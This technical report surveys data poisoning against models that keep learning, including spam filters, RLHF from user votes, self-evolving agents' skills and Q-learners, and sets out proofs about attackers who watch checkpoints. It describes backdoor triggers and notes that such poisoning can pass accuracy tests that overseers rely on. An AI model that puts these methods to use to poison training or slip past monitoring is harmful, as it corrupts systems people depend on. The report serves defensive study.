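# Data poisoning by attackers who watch a model train, and what it means for oversight

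## Data poisoning, models that keep learning, and what an attacker can see

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data that a machine-learning model learns from so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The model is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the program fits a set of examples. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the program's behaviour without touching its code. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counts both inserting new examples and modifying existing ones as data poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It dates the first known attack, on software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, to 2006. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

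Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every night on the messages that users marked as spam or as wanted during the day. An attacker with a few hundred accounts can send messages to them, mark each one however they like, and so supply a small part of that night's training data.

### What attackers want and what limits them

The attacker may want the filter to stop being useful. In the 2008 attack that NIST describes, Nelson and colleagues fed spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email to a filter, which then blocked more legitimate mail.

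A targeted attack is narrower. For example, a business might want the filter to send its rival's invoices to the spam folder but otherwise work as before. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant one in a spam filter, an attacker could send ordinary advertising spam with an odd phrase in the footer and mark it all as wanted. Months later, the attacker puts the same phrase in fraud emails, and the filter lets them through. The attacker has to act twice, once in the training data and once when the filter is in use.

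Some of these aims are easier to notice than others. According to NIST, general damage usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, whereas targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging to defend against". A provider that tests its filter on ten thousand typical emails will notice a broad loss of accuracy at once, but those emails are unlikely to include the rival's invoices or the odd phrase.

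Researchers limit the attacker's power by quantity and kind. The quantity is the poisoning rate, ε, which is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Even a tiny share can be useful to an attacker. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, describes earlier work on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of it, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to. The share may also be the wrong measure. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that the success of poisoning depends on the absolute number of malicious examples, not their proportion. If that holds widely, a bigger dataset gives no extra protection.

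Studies also differ in how much control the attacker has over when poisoned examples arrive. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) lets the attacker choose up to K examples in a stream to alter. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) leaves the timing to chance. At each step, the learner receives the attacker's example with probability ε and a clean one otherwise, as it would if a small fraction of a large user population were malicious. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) lets the attacker alter every example but penalizes each change. Results from the three set-ups are not directly comparable, because choosing when to attack gives the attacker in the first an advantage that the other two do not offer in the same form.

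The attacker can usually submit only certain kinds of data points. Wang and Chaudhuri assume the learner forces every feature of every example into the range from −1 to 1, since otherwise one extreme value could shift the model arbitrarily far. In other settings, the attacker supplies the example but not its label. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing platform, but antivirus tools determine whether it is labeled malicious.

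### Learning that continues

In the textbook case, a developer collects a dataset, trains a model on it once and releases the model. An attacker then has to finish poisoning the data before training begins. An attacker under this constraint is called a static attacker.

Online learning means updating a model as each data point or small batch arrives. Bose and colleagues write one step of it as

θ(t+1) = F(θ(t), z(t))

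Here θ(t) is the parameters after t steps, z(t) is the next example, and F is the training procedure. The new model depends on the old model and the latest example. Earlier examples matter only through their effect on θ(t).

Their simplest case is a learner that estimates an average. If we leave out a term that pulls the estimate towards zero, the update rule is θ(t+1) = (1 − η)θ(t) + ηz(t), where η, the learning rate, sets how far each new value z(t) moves the estimate θ(t). Suppose η = 0.1, the estimate starts at 0, and the learner sees twenty clean values of 0 and one poisoned value of 10. If the poisoned value comes last, the final estimate is 1. If it comes first, the twenty clean values that follow reduce the estimate to about 0.12. The ordinary average of the twenty-one values is about 0.48 regardless of their order.

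So the order of the data now matters, though how much depends on the learner. If η shrinks as 1/t, the rule becomes the ordinary average again and order has no effect. If η shrinks faster than that, early values weigh most. The attacker's aim matters too. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two cases. In the first, only the final model counts, as when a company trains on a stream and then ships the result. In the second, the model is in use throughout training and the attacker wants to do harm at every step. A burst of poison just before the end may work well in the first case but do almost nothing for the attacker in the second.

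For most learners, the effect of an example also depends on the current state of the model. A filter that already treats a phrase as a sure sign of spam changes little when it is trained on another spam message containing that phrase. Hillel and colleagues use this fact in their attack on language models. They choose prompts to which the model gives the harmful answer sometimes but not always, because a model that always gives it has little left to learn. An attacker who knows the model's current state can pick examples that will still change it.

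Even an email filter that the provider rebuilds from scratch every night gives the attacker useful information. The order of the emails may not matter much in that case, but the attacker can test Tuesday's filter before writing Wednesday's poisoned emails. Watching requires a series of releases, with new data added between them.

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or datasets while trying to keep what it learned earlier. The persistent difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, describes as a sharp decline on previous tasks when the model trains on new ones. For example, a filter that first learns English spam and then Portuguese spam may get worse at English. In the update rule, z(t) becomes a whole dataset instead of a single email. An attacker can exploit the link between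 tasks. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), the attacker poisons the current dataset to do the most damage across every task the model has trained on so far.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate higher. In the classic version, the developer first trains a reward model on human ratings, and the reward model then scores answers in place of a person. Other versions train the model directly on the ratings. Some ratings come from paid staff, but Hillel and colleagues point out that providers also periodically update their models with ordinary users' votes. Each saved version of the model is a checkpoint, and in the next round users vote on answers from the checkpoint then in use. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* describes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as constantly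 adapting to new data and feedback. This is too strong if it suggests that each conversation changes the model, because updates come in rounds.

The rounds can be short, however. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. The online course Daily Dose of DS dates the announcement to March 2026.

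Agents that learn in use are the newest case. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) defines a self-evolving agent as one that uses experience and feedback to update its own reusable state, which may be its memory, skills, tools or parameters. A stored record counts only if it shapes later behaviour. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) describes how skills are updated, in a form very close to the rule above. After each batch of tasks, a component called the evolver takes the current set of skills and the record of what happened, and produces the next set of skills. The language model's parameters can stay fixed throughout, so a developer who guards only that model's training data would miss where this kind of learning happens.

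### What the attacker can see

An attacker's knowledge can range from almost nothing to everything that will ever reach the learner.

1. **Nothing about the data or model in hand.** The spammer sends messages and hopes. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies an attacker of this sort, an ordinary web user who posts text without knowing which pages a developer will collect. Even this attacker can run publicly released filtering tools while preparing the text.

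2. **The clean sample.** The spammer gets hold of the day's honest emails and their labels before corrupting any, but never sees the filter. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare this sample-adaptive attacker with one who must commit to a corruption before anyone draws the sample.

3. **Answers from each released checkpoint.** Every morning the spammer sends test messages to an account of their own and notes which ones arrive. Users of a chatbot have this kind of access by default. The attacker in Hillel and colleagues chooses the prompt and the vote, while the model produces the text that receives the vote.

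4. **The parameters at every step.** The spammer has a copy of the filter itself after each update. This sounds far-fetched for email but is normal in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and a central server combines their updates and sends the result back to them. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues sees the current model and each data point as it arrives, but nothing later. The dynamic attacker of Bose and colleagues, who sees the whole course of training so far, belongs here too.

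5. **The whole future stream.** The spammer knows every email that will arrive this year, and in what order. Zhang and colleagues call such attackers clairvoyant and place the attacker of Wang and Chaudhuri among them.

An adaptive attacker observes the model or its updates during training and chooses later poison in response. This requires at least access to released checkpoints. The boundary between seeing a model's answers and seeing its parameters is not firm, because attackers have inferred hidden parameters from a model's predictions alone. Bose and colleagues cite work showing this to defend their generous assumptions about the attacker.

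A clairvoyant attacker knows the starting model, the update rule and every future training example. If training involves no chance, this attacker can calculate each later state of the model in advance, and so could choose all the poison before training starts, without watching the model train. Experiments with clairvoyant attackers therefore measure the value of foreknowledge. They can show the most that watching might achieve, but not what it does achieve. Bose and colleagues and ServiceNow both cite Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments as evidence that attackers who observe and react are stronger, but Wang and Chaudhuri compared attackers who took the order of the data stream into account with attackers who ignored it.

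Whether an attacker knows the defence is separate from whether it can watch the model train. A spammer might learn that the provider discards any email that looks too unlike the rest, and write poison that looks ordinary without ever testing the filter. This attacker is defence-aware but static. In *Stealth by Conformity* (2025), by contrast, the attacker in a federated system sees the shared model in every round but does not know the rule the server uses to combine updates. Wang and Chaudhuri assume their attacker knows both the data stream and any defence, because they consider secrecy a poor basis for security.

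The literature uses "adaptive" for several kinds of attack. Blanc and Valiant use it for an attacker who has seen the sample, *Stealth by Conformity* uses it for one who follows the model from round to round, and NIST uses it for attacks that take account of the defence in place. A claim that a defence survives "adaptive attacks" may therefore cover only attackers who knew about the defence, and not those who can watch it work.

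### Oversight and the value of watching

Oversight here means people's ability to see what a model is learning, judge it and undo it. The staff who run the nightly filter have until morning to look at what changed, and they judge it by tests that a backdoored filter will probably pass. If each night's filter is trained from the previous one, deleting the bad emails won't undo the damage, because those emails have already shaped the parameters. The staff would have to restore an earlier copy and lose what the filter has since learned from legitimate emails, or take the system offline, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay in 2016. An adaptive attacker can also observe the repair. If the staff restore last week's version on Tuesday, the attacker will see the change in the results of Wednesday's test messages.

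To measure how much watching helps an attacker, we can compare an adaptive attacker with a static one who has the same aim, poisoning rate and allowed data points. The adaptive attacker can always ignore what they see, so the best adaptive attack is never worse than the best static one, but it may be no better. In the averaging example, an attacker who wants the estimate as high as possible should send the highest allowed value every time, and gains nothing by watching. But an attacker who wants to hold the estimate close to a particular wrong number does benefit, because honest data keeps pushing the estimate up or down at random, and they need to see where it is to know which way to push it back.

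## Proofs about attackers who see the data before corrupting it

A spammer who has read the day's honest emails knows more than one who hasn't, but less than one who can test the filter. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely how much an attacker gains from seeing the honest data without being able to test the filter.

They compare two static attackers, this sample-adaptive one and an oblivious one who has to commit to a corruption before anyone draws the sample. The oblivious attacker may know the learning algorithm and what honest email looks like in general.

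Blanc and Valiant prove that, for every type of corruption, an attacker who sees the data before corrupting it is equivalent to one who does not, up to a polynomial factor in the sample size. A developer can therefore make up for the attacker's knowledge by collecting more data, and the amount needed grows as a fixed power of the original amount rather than exponentially.

### The theorem

Blanc and Valiant describe the attacker's powers with a cost function, which lets them cover every type of corruption at once. The function ρ(x, y) is the cost of changing example x into example y. Leaving an example unchanged has zero cost, and a change the attacker cannot make has infinite cost. If the spammer can alter 5% of the emails in any way, every change costs 20 and the average cost per email must not exceed 1. If the spammer can change only the labels, any change to the text has infinite cost.

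The sample-adaptive attacker sees the honest examples S(1), …, S(n) and can replace them with any S′(1), …, S′(n) for which

(1/n) Σ ρ(S(i), S′(i)) ≤ 1

The oblivious attacker instead replaces the distribution D of honest examples with another distribution D′, and the learner receives n independent draws from D′. D′ must be close enough to D that draws x from D can be paired with draws x′ from D′ so that the expected value of ρ(x, x′) is at most 1. The budget is the same on average, but the oblivious attacker must decide how to treat each possible email without knowing which ones will occur.

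The defence is simple. The developer collects m examples instead of n, the attacker corrupts them, and the developer runs the original algorithm on n of them chosen at random. Now take any yes-or-no test of the result, such as whether the trained filter lets a certain fraud email through. Each attacker has some highest probability of getting a yes. Blanc and Valiant prove that the sample-adaptive attacker's best probability against the new procedure is within ε of the oblivious attacker's best probability against the original one, provided that

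m = O(n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴)

ε is the allowed error in the comparison, not the poisoning rate. The degree d is the largest number of values that the attacker can give to any one example, including the value it already has. If the spammer can only flip labels between "spam" and "wanted", or can only delete emails, d is 2. If they can replace an email with any other, d is the number of possible emails. The O hides a constant factor.

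The bound requires an impractical amount of data. With n = 1,000, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring the constant, the developer must collect about 5 × 10¹⁵ examples to use a thousand of them. If the attacker can replace each example with any string of 1,000 bits, the figure rises to about 5 × 10²¹. A developer who already has a billion examples could use only about 21 of them, even with d = 2. Subsampling may well work with far less data than the proof requires, and Blanc and Valiant recommend that practitioners try it, but the theorem gives no guarantee at realistic dataset sizes.

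### Why a random subset blunts the attacker's knowledge

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what an attacker loses when an algorithm uses a random subset of the data. An algorithm counts the 1s in a large sample of fair coin flips and accepts if the count is a multiple of 100. A sample-adaptive attacker, who sees the sample, never needs to change more than 50 flips to make the algorithm accept. An oblivious attacker can make 1s more or less common, but has almost no influence over whether the count is a multiple of 100. If the algorithm counts only a random subset of the flips, the sample-adaptive attacker is in much the same position. They can still shift the share of 1s in the whole collection, but they can't precisely adjust the count in a subset that hasn't been chosen yet.

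Some attacks do survive subsampling, however. Suppose the attacker may change up to half of the coin flips. They see which side is in the majority and turn all the other coins to match. Any two flips the algorithm picks will then agree, with both heads half the time and both tails the other half. No single oblivious attack produces this pattern, because independent flips that come up heads half the time will sometimes disagree. But an oblivious attacker can reproduce it exactly by tossing a private coin beforehand to choose between all heads and all tails.

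Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, any sample-adaptive attack looks almost the same as a random mixture of oblivious attacks. The mixture succeeds no more often than the best attack in it, so at least one oblivious attack succeeds about as often as the sample-adaptive one.

The n⁴ comes from a trade-off in the proof. Blanc and Valiant imagine revealing k of the corrupted examples at random. In the coin example, one revealed flip shows whether the coins are all heads or all tails. With k at about n² ln d/ε², small groups of the remaining examples become nearly independent of one another, as they would be under an oblivious attack. But conditioning on the revealed examples may leave a distribution that no oblivious attacker would be allowed to create. The resulting error is about n√(k ln d/m). To keep it below ε, m must be about n²k ln d/ε², and substituting the value of k gives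 the bound.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues had conjectured in 2022 that subsampling would work in general, and had proved it for attackers who can only add examples. Their proof relied on the possible additions being the same whatever the honest data turns out to be, whereas the effect of deleting the seventeenth email depends on what that email says. They also proved an equivalence, without the subsampling step, for statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data, such as the share of spam that contains the word "invoice". As far as they knew, every statistical algorithm with proven robustness to adversarial noise could be put in this form. If so, an attacker would gain little from seeing the data when a developer uses an algorithm with proven robustness.

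### What keeping the data secret is worth

Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data does not offer much more robustness than public data. "Not much" here means a polynomial factor, which can be large.

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, are more hopeful about secrecy. They point out that if oblivious attackers are strictly weaker, hiding the training data could be a partial defence, and they find a standard problem where these attackers are weaker. In Gaussian mean testing, each example is a list of D measurements with bell-curve noise. The tester must decide whether the true average is zero or lies at least a distance α from zero, in an unknown direction. For suitable settings, n examples are enough against an oblivious attacker, but a sample-adaptive attacker raises the requirement to about n^(4/3), for example from a million examples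 to a hundred million.

When D is very large compared with everything else, the tester needs about Dε³/α⁴ examples against an oblivious attacker and Dε²/α⁴ against a sample-adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker's knowledge therefore multiplies the data requirement by about 100. The noise in the honest examples never cancels perfectly, so they always lean slightly in some random direction. An attacker who sees them can add points that lean the same way, while an oblivious attacker has to guess the direction, and in thousands of dimensions a guess will almost certainly be close to perpendicular to it. Canonne and colleagues show that the larger requirement holds even if the attacker can only add points, so the gap doesn't come from choosing which honest examples to remove.

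A developer may not be able to get this benefit, however, because the test that needs less data is too slow to run on large problems. Canonne and colleagues also give strong evidence that every fast test needs the larger amount of data even when the attacker is oblivious. The closely related task of estimating the average, rather than testing whether it is zero, takes the same amount of data against either attacker.

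The gap is also small when the tester is choosing between two fully specified distributions. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that, over a wide range of poisoning rates, the tester needs similar sample sizes against the two kinds of attacker once the rate is adjusted slightly.

In Blanc and Valiant's example of a gap, a provider wants to estimate how many accounts are active on a network with up to N accounts, by drawing messages at random and noting the senders. All active accounts send equally often. If few accounts are active, the same sender soon appears twice, and about √N messages are enough to tell. An oblivious attacker who can suppress half of the messages can't prevent repeats, because they don't know which senders the provider will draw. A sample-adaptive attacker can delete the duplicates, so the provider needs about N messages instead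 of √N. For a million accounts, that means roughly a million messages instead of a thousand. So for some tasks the developer must at least square the sample size, and the worst case for attackers who delete data lies between n² and the theorem's n⁴.

Results about a single algorithm can make the attacker's knowledge look more valuable than it is. In an experiment on a simple classifier in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an attacker who saw the data raised the classifier's error in proportion to the number of poisoned points, while three oblivious strategies had no consistent effect over 20 trials. A better oblivious strategy might have done more, and a different learner might have resisted both kinds of attack. The paper also proves that a common method for selecting relevant features often fails against an attacker who sees the data but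 succeeds against an oblivious one. According to Blanc, Lange and colleagues, the method would succeed against both if it subsampled the data first.

The equivalence also applies only when both attackers can make the same kinds of change. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an attacker who receives a random share of the examples to corrupt with one who picks which examples to corrupt. If the learner has to cope with any distribution of inputs, picking adds little. If the distribution is fixed, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, an attacker who picks can defeat every efficient learner at a poisoning rate arbitrarily many times lower than the other attacker would need. The proof uses examples that hide a secret key. An attacker with a random share can contradict a piece of the key, but the learner can tell from the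 contradiction that this piece is unreliable. An attacker who picks can replace the piece without leaving a trace. The example is artificial, but it is a reason to consider whether an attacker can choose which examples to poison.

### A case where more data never helps

In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a problem that a learner can solve when an oblivious attacker adds points, but not when a sample-adaptive attacker does, however much data the learner collects. The learner has to identify an unknown distribution from a known family. Each distribution usually produces the same uninformative value, sometimes a random member of a particular finite set of numbers, and very occasionally a tag that names the set. With uncorrupted data, the learner only has to wait for a tag.

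When the true set is large, the sample-adaptive attacker looks at the numbers in the sample, finds a much smaller set that contains all of them, and adds tags for that set. When the true set is small, the attacker adds tags for a large set that contains it. Either way, the learner sees tags for both. Both sets are so much bigger than the sample that the numbers almost never repeat, so the learner can't use them to tell which set is real. An oblivious attacker can also add false tags, but it can't choose a small set to fit the sample, because the sample hasn't been drawn yet. Lechner and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Ben-David and colleagues that any family a learner can identify from honest data remains learnable against oblivious attackers who only add points.

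This does not contradict Blanc and Valiant's theorem, because the numbers in this problem have no upper limit. An attacker who can add any of infinitely many points has an infinite degree d, so the formula for m gives no finite sample size. Lechner and colleagues make the same point and conclude that some dependence on the number of possible examples is unavoidable. The theorem does apply to deletion, where d is 2 even when the numbers are unlimited. It requires the same result for both attackers, and the family is indeed unlearnable against both.

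This result has little practical importance. Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived, and real computers store each example in a limited number of bits, which makes d finite. But the result does show that the (ln d)² in the bound is not just an artifact of the proof.

### Learners that update as they go

In all of these problems, the learner receives its data in one batch. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) studies a learner that makes a prediction in every round. The attacker picks a distribution from a permitted class, an example is drawn from it at random, and the learner predicts the label before seeing the one the attacker assigned. The learner succeeds if its average error approaches that of the best fixed rule in some family. An oblivious attacker fixes all the distributions and labelling rules in advance,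 while an adaptive attacker chooses them each round after seeing the learner's earlier predictions. The adaptive attacker is much closer to one who watches a model than anything in Blanc and Valiant's theorem.

For certain families of rules, the learner can succeed against every oblivious attacker but not against every adaptive one, even when the family is too simple to label any two examples in all four possible ways. The rules in such a family correspond to paths down a branching tree. An adaptive attacker sees where the last example landed and chooses a distribution that is likely to put the next one further down the same branch, where the learner is still unsure. An oblivious attacker can't do this because they don't know in advance where the random draws will land.

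For linear classifiers, such as spam filters that add up a weight for each word, any restriction on the attacker that makes learning possible in the oblivious case also makes it possible in the adaptive case, though perhaps more slowly. So how much an attacker gains by watching depends on the learning task. Blanchard and Kpotufe do not measure this gain for data poisoning itself, since their attacker influences every example rather than a small share.

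### Where the equivalence stops

Blanc and Valiant's theorem concerns one fixed sample, which the attacker corrupts once. Their closest setting to a stream has an attacker who fills random positions in a sequence and sees only the examples before each one. They prove that this attacker, too, is equivalent to an oblivious one who adds points, but the attacker never sees a partly trained model.

Suppose the email provider trained each night on a random subset of the day's mail. With enough mail, this would cancel out the spammer's advantage from knowing that day's honest messages, but not the advantage from having tested the filter that morning. Even the oblivious attacker in the theorem may know the learning algorithm, which includes the previous filter if each night's training continues from it. Once the provider releases the new filter, the spammer can also learn about the random choice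 by sending test messages to find out which poison had an effect, then adjust the next day's emails. The theorem puts no limit on what an attacker can achieve by repeating this. That is a control problem, because each poisoned example changes the model that the next one will act on.

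## Proofs about attackers who see the model between updates

In their 2019 paper on online poisoning, Zhang and colleagues wrote the attack as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which each action changes the state that the next choice starts from. This lets the attacker apply the control engineering methods that carmakers and oil refineries use every day.

### Poisoning as a series of decisions

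Suppose the spam filter updates after every message, and the attacker can alter each message on its way in. One step then has four parts.

1. The state is the pair (θ(t), z(t)), meaning the current filter and the honest message that has just arrived.
2. The action is the message a(t) that the attacker passes on in place of z(t). The two may be identical.
3. The cost is λ × (how far the filter is from what the attacker wants) + (how much a(t) differs from z(t)). The attacker picks λ, which sets how much alteration a given amount of progress is worth.
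4. The next state is the updated filter, θ(t+1) = F(θ(t), a(t)), together with a new honest message drawn at random from a distribution P.

The attacker wants to minimize the expected total cost, where a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for a little over a third of its original value.

The solution is a policy, a rule that gives an altered message for every combination of filter and incoming message. If the people repairing the filter restore last week's version, the attacker can continue by looking up the altered messages for that version. Changing the training procedure F would disrupt the attack more, because the attacker worked out the policy for the old procedure.

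The attacker can't compute the best policy exactly without knowing P. Zhang and colleagues instead have the attacker replan at every step. The attacker estimates P from the messages seen so far, draws a run of future messages from that estimate, and works out the best series of alterations for it, but carries out only the first. When the next message arrives, the attacker updates the estimate, looks at the new filter and plans again. A mistaken forecast does limited damage to the attack because the attacker never commits to more than one step of any plan.

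Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what the attacker loses by working from an estimate. If C is the highest possible cost of a single step, the loss is at most

γCε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the estimation error, not the poisoning rate. It is the sum, over all possible messages, of the difference between the true and estimated probabilities. A wrong estimate distorts the attacker's forecast of future costs at each step by at most γεC/(2(1 − γ)). Summing this distortion over all later steps multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − γ). The bound then doubles because the attacker may both overrate the policy they choose and underrate the one they should have chosen.

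This guarantee is weak in practice. The total cost can never exceed C/(1 − γ) anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.01 when γ = 0.99. The paper's theorem on how fast the estimate improves with data implies that, if there are 1,000 possible messages, the attacker needs to see about 14 million messages before the bound is informative. The attackers in the paper's experiments did well with far less data.

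The bound also does not establish how much an attacker gains by watching the model. It compares an attacker who knows P with one who estimates it, and both see the model at every step. The theorem includes neither a static attacker nor a clairvoyant one.

### A learner with one number

We can easily compute how much an attacker gains by watching the running average from the start of the report. This calculation is our own and doesn't come from any of the papers. The learner updates its estimate θ of the average with each new value z, using the rule θ ← 0.9θ + 0.1z. Honest values have mean 0 and variance 1. Each value has a 5% chance of coming from the attacker, who can send any number between −3 and 3.

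Suppose first that the attacker wants the estimate to be as wrong as possible in either direction, so the measure of success is the long-run average of θ². Squaring the update rule and taking averages gives

E[θ²] after the update = 0.81 E[θ²] + 0.18 E[θz] + 0.01 E[z²]

In the long run, E[θ²] is the same before and after the update, so

0.19 E[θ²] = 0.18 E[θz] + 0.01 E[z²]

Without poison, z is independent of θ, so E[θz] = 0. Since E[z²] = 1, the squared error is 0.01/0.19, or about 0.053.

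If the attacker always sends +3, E[z²] rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.4. The average of z is 0.15, and the estimate settles around that number, so E[θz] = 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. The right-hand side is 0.00405 + 0.014, and the squared error is about 0.095. No static attack does better, because every value of size 3 adds the same amount to E[z²], and keeping the sign constant moves the average furthest.

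An attacker who watches can send +3 when the estimate is above zero and −3 when it is below. E[z²] is still 1.4, but E[θz] is now 0.05 × 3 × E|θ|. If the estimate roughly follows a bell curve, E|θ| is about 0.8x, where x is the square root of E[θ²]. Then 0.19x² = 0.0216x + 0.014, so x is about 0.334 and the squared error is about 0.11.

Watching therefore raises the error by about 17%, or by about 40% if we count only the error the attacker adds. The static attacker does less damage whenever the estimate is negative, because +3 then pulls the estimate back towards the truth.

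The update rule also confirms that watching doesn't help an attacker who only wants the estimate to be as high as possible. A poisoned value p followed by t more updates adds 0.1 × 0.9^t × p to the final estimate, whatever θ was when p arrived. The attacker who watches and the one who doesn't therefore both send +3 every time and raise the average estimate by 0.15.

Watching the model can help the attacker again if the learner rejects unusual values. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies an intrusion detector that keeps a running average of normal network traffic and accepts only points within a distance r of it. The attacker wants to move the average close enough to a particular exploit that the detector accepts it. The best point to send is always at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit, and this edge moves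 with the average.

An attacker who tracks the average and supplies a share ν of the data can shift it by up to ν/(1 − ν) times r. An attacker who can't see the average and keeps sending points at the original edge shifts it by about ν times r. At a share of 5%, the shifts are 0.053r and 0.05r, so tracking the average hardly matters. At 50% they are r and 0.5r, although an attacker who predicted the drift without seeing the average could recover part of the difference. Kloft and Laskov's formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting all honest traffic during the attack.

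In their analysis, how the detector weights old data matters much more than how much of the detector the attacker can see. Suppose the attacker supplies all the new data and needs to move the average by 5r. If the detector gives each new point a weight of 1/1,000, this takes 5,000 points. If it starts with 1,000 points and weights all data equally, old and new, it takes at least 147,000. But a detector that never discounts old data adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic.

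### How far the attacker must alter the labels

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, calculate how strong an attack on labels has to be. A "teacher" function supplies the correct label for each input, and a "student" model learns from the labels after the attacker has altered them. The attacker wants the student to match a different function, the target. They move each label a fraction *a* of the way from the correct value to the target's value, so *a* = 0 leaves the label unchanged and *a* = 1 replaces it with the target's. At each step, the attacker incurs one penalty for the student's remaining distance from the target and another for the size of the alteration, and a parameter *C* sets the weight of the second penalty.

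For a linear student that trains on very large batches, the best attack settles at a = 1/(C + 1), and the student ends up that fraction of the way from the teacher to the target. When C = 1, for example, the attacker's labels and the student both end up halfway.

If the target is the exact opposite of the truth, a student that has moved a fraction d of the way there gives scores equal to (1 − 2d) times the correct ones. While d is below one half, the scores shrink but keep their sign, so the student still classifies every input correctly. Above one half, it gets every input wrong. Accuracy therefore drops straight from 100% to zero at C = 1. At d = 0.49, an accuracy test would find no fault, even though the scores would have shrunk to 2% of their proper size. Staff who also tracked the size of the scores would notice the attack before accuracy fell.

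The drop is more gradual when batches are small. Margiotta and colleagues also found a collapse beyond a critical strength in image classifiers, including large networks where only the last layer was being trained.

An attacker who controls only part of the data has a much harder task. If they can alter a share ρ of the labels in each large batch, the penalty for altering labels effectively rises from C to C/ρ. With 5% of the labels, the attacker would have to move each one by ten times the distance to the target to bring the student halfway there. That is impossible if the only labels are "spam" and "wanted". An attacker who can only replace labels with the target's own would get a student of this kind about 5% of the way.

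Margiotta and colleagues find that attackers gain from seeing the model and the incoming data when batches are small. They study a greedy attacker, who sees the student's parameters and the current batch and plans one update ahead. With batches of P examples, this attacker brings the student a fraction

d = 1/(C × P/(P + 2) + 1)

of the way to the target. At C = 1 and one example per batch, d is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for very large batches, and the attacker alters the labels by only half as much on average. They save their effort for the inputs whose labels will move the student most. In a large batch, these differences cancel out as long as every label has to move by the same fraction. If the attacker can alter each label separately, d is 0.75 for any batch size.

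However, most of this gain seems to come from seeing the inputs. When the learning rate is small, the formula for the student's average position depends on its parameters only through their average, so an attacker who saw every input but used the student's long-run average parameters in place of its current ones would move the student just as far on average.

### A learner that chooses where to go

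In all the cases so far, the clean training data do not depend on what the model has learned. They do in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, because the program's actions determine which situations it encounters.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study attacks on a standard method called Q-learning. The learner keeps a table with a score for every action in every state, which estimates the total reward that will follow. It usually takes the action with the highest score, but sometimes acts at random in order to explore. After taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, it updates the score:

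Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + δ + γ × the highest score in s′)

Here α is the learning rate, r is the true reward, and δ is the amount, between −Δ and Δ, that the attacker adds to it. γ is now the learner's discount factor. The attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy, with as few steps as possible on which the learner's table doesn't match that policy.

The adaptive attacker sees the whole table. The paper's non-adaptive attacker fixes in advance how much to add for each combination of state, action and next state, so it needs to know what the learner just did but never looks at what the learner has learned.

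The paper's main example is a chain of five states in a row. The learner starts next to a goal at the right-hand end. Each move costs 0.1, and reaching the goal earns 1. An honest learner discovers that it should always go right. The attacker wants it to go right everywhere except at the far left, where it should keep walking into the wall. Zhang and colleagues find four thresholds for Δ:

| Threshold | Value on the chain | What it guarantees |
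|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | 0.0069 | Below this, the learner ends up with the correct policy despite the attack |
| Δ2 | 0.0069 | Below this, the attacker can't keep the target policy in place |
| Δ3 | 0.132 | Above this, a fixed rule eventually succeeds |
| Δ4 | 1 | Above this, the fast adaptive attack succeeds within its guaranteed time |

The first threshold follows from the discount factor γ. Adding Δ to every reward raises a score by at most Δ/(1 − γ), or 10Δ when γ = 0.9. The attacker can raise one action's score by this much and lower another's by the same amount, so the attack will fail if the scores of the best and second-best actions differ by more than 20Δ in every state. Zhang and colleagues suggest defending against this by designing rewards that make the difference large. The upper thresholds are cautious, since both kinds of attack still worked in simulation at Δ = 0.1.

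### Leading the learner to the lesson

The attacker can change the score of an action only when the learner takes it. On the chain, the learner must reach the far left before the attacker can teach it to walk into the wall there. It becomes less likely to get there as it learns to go right.

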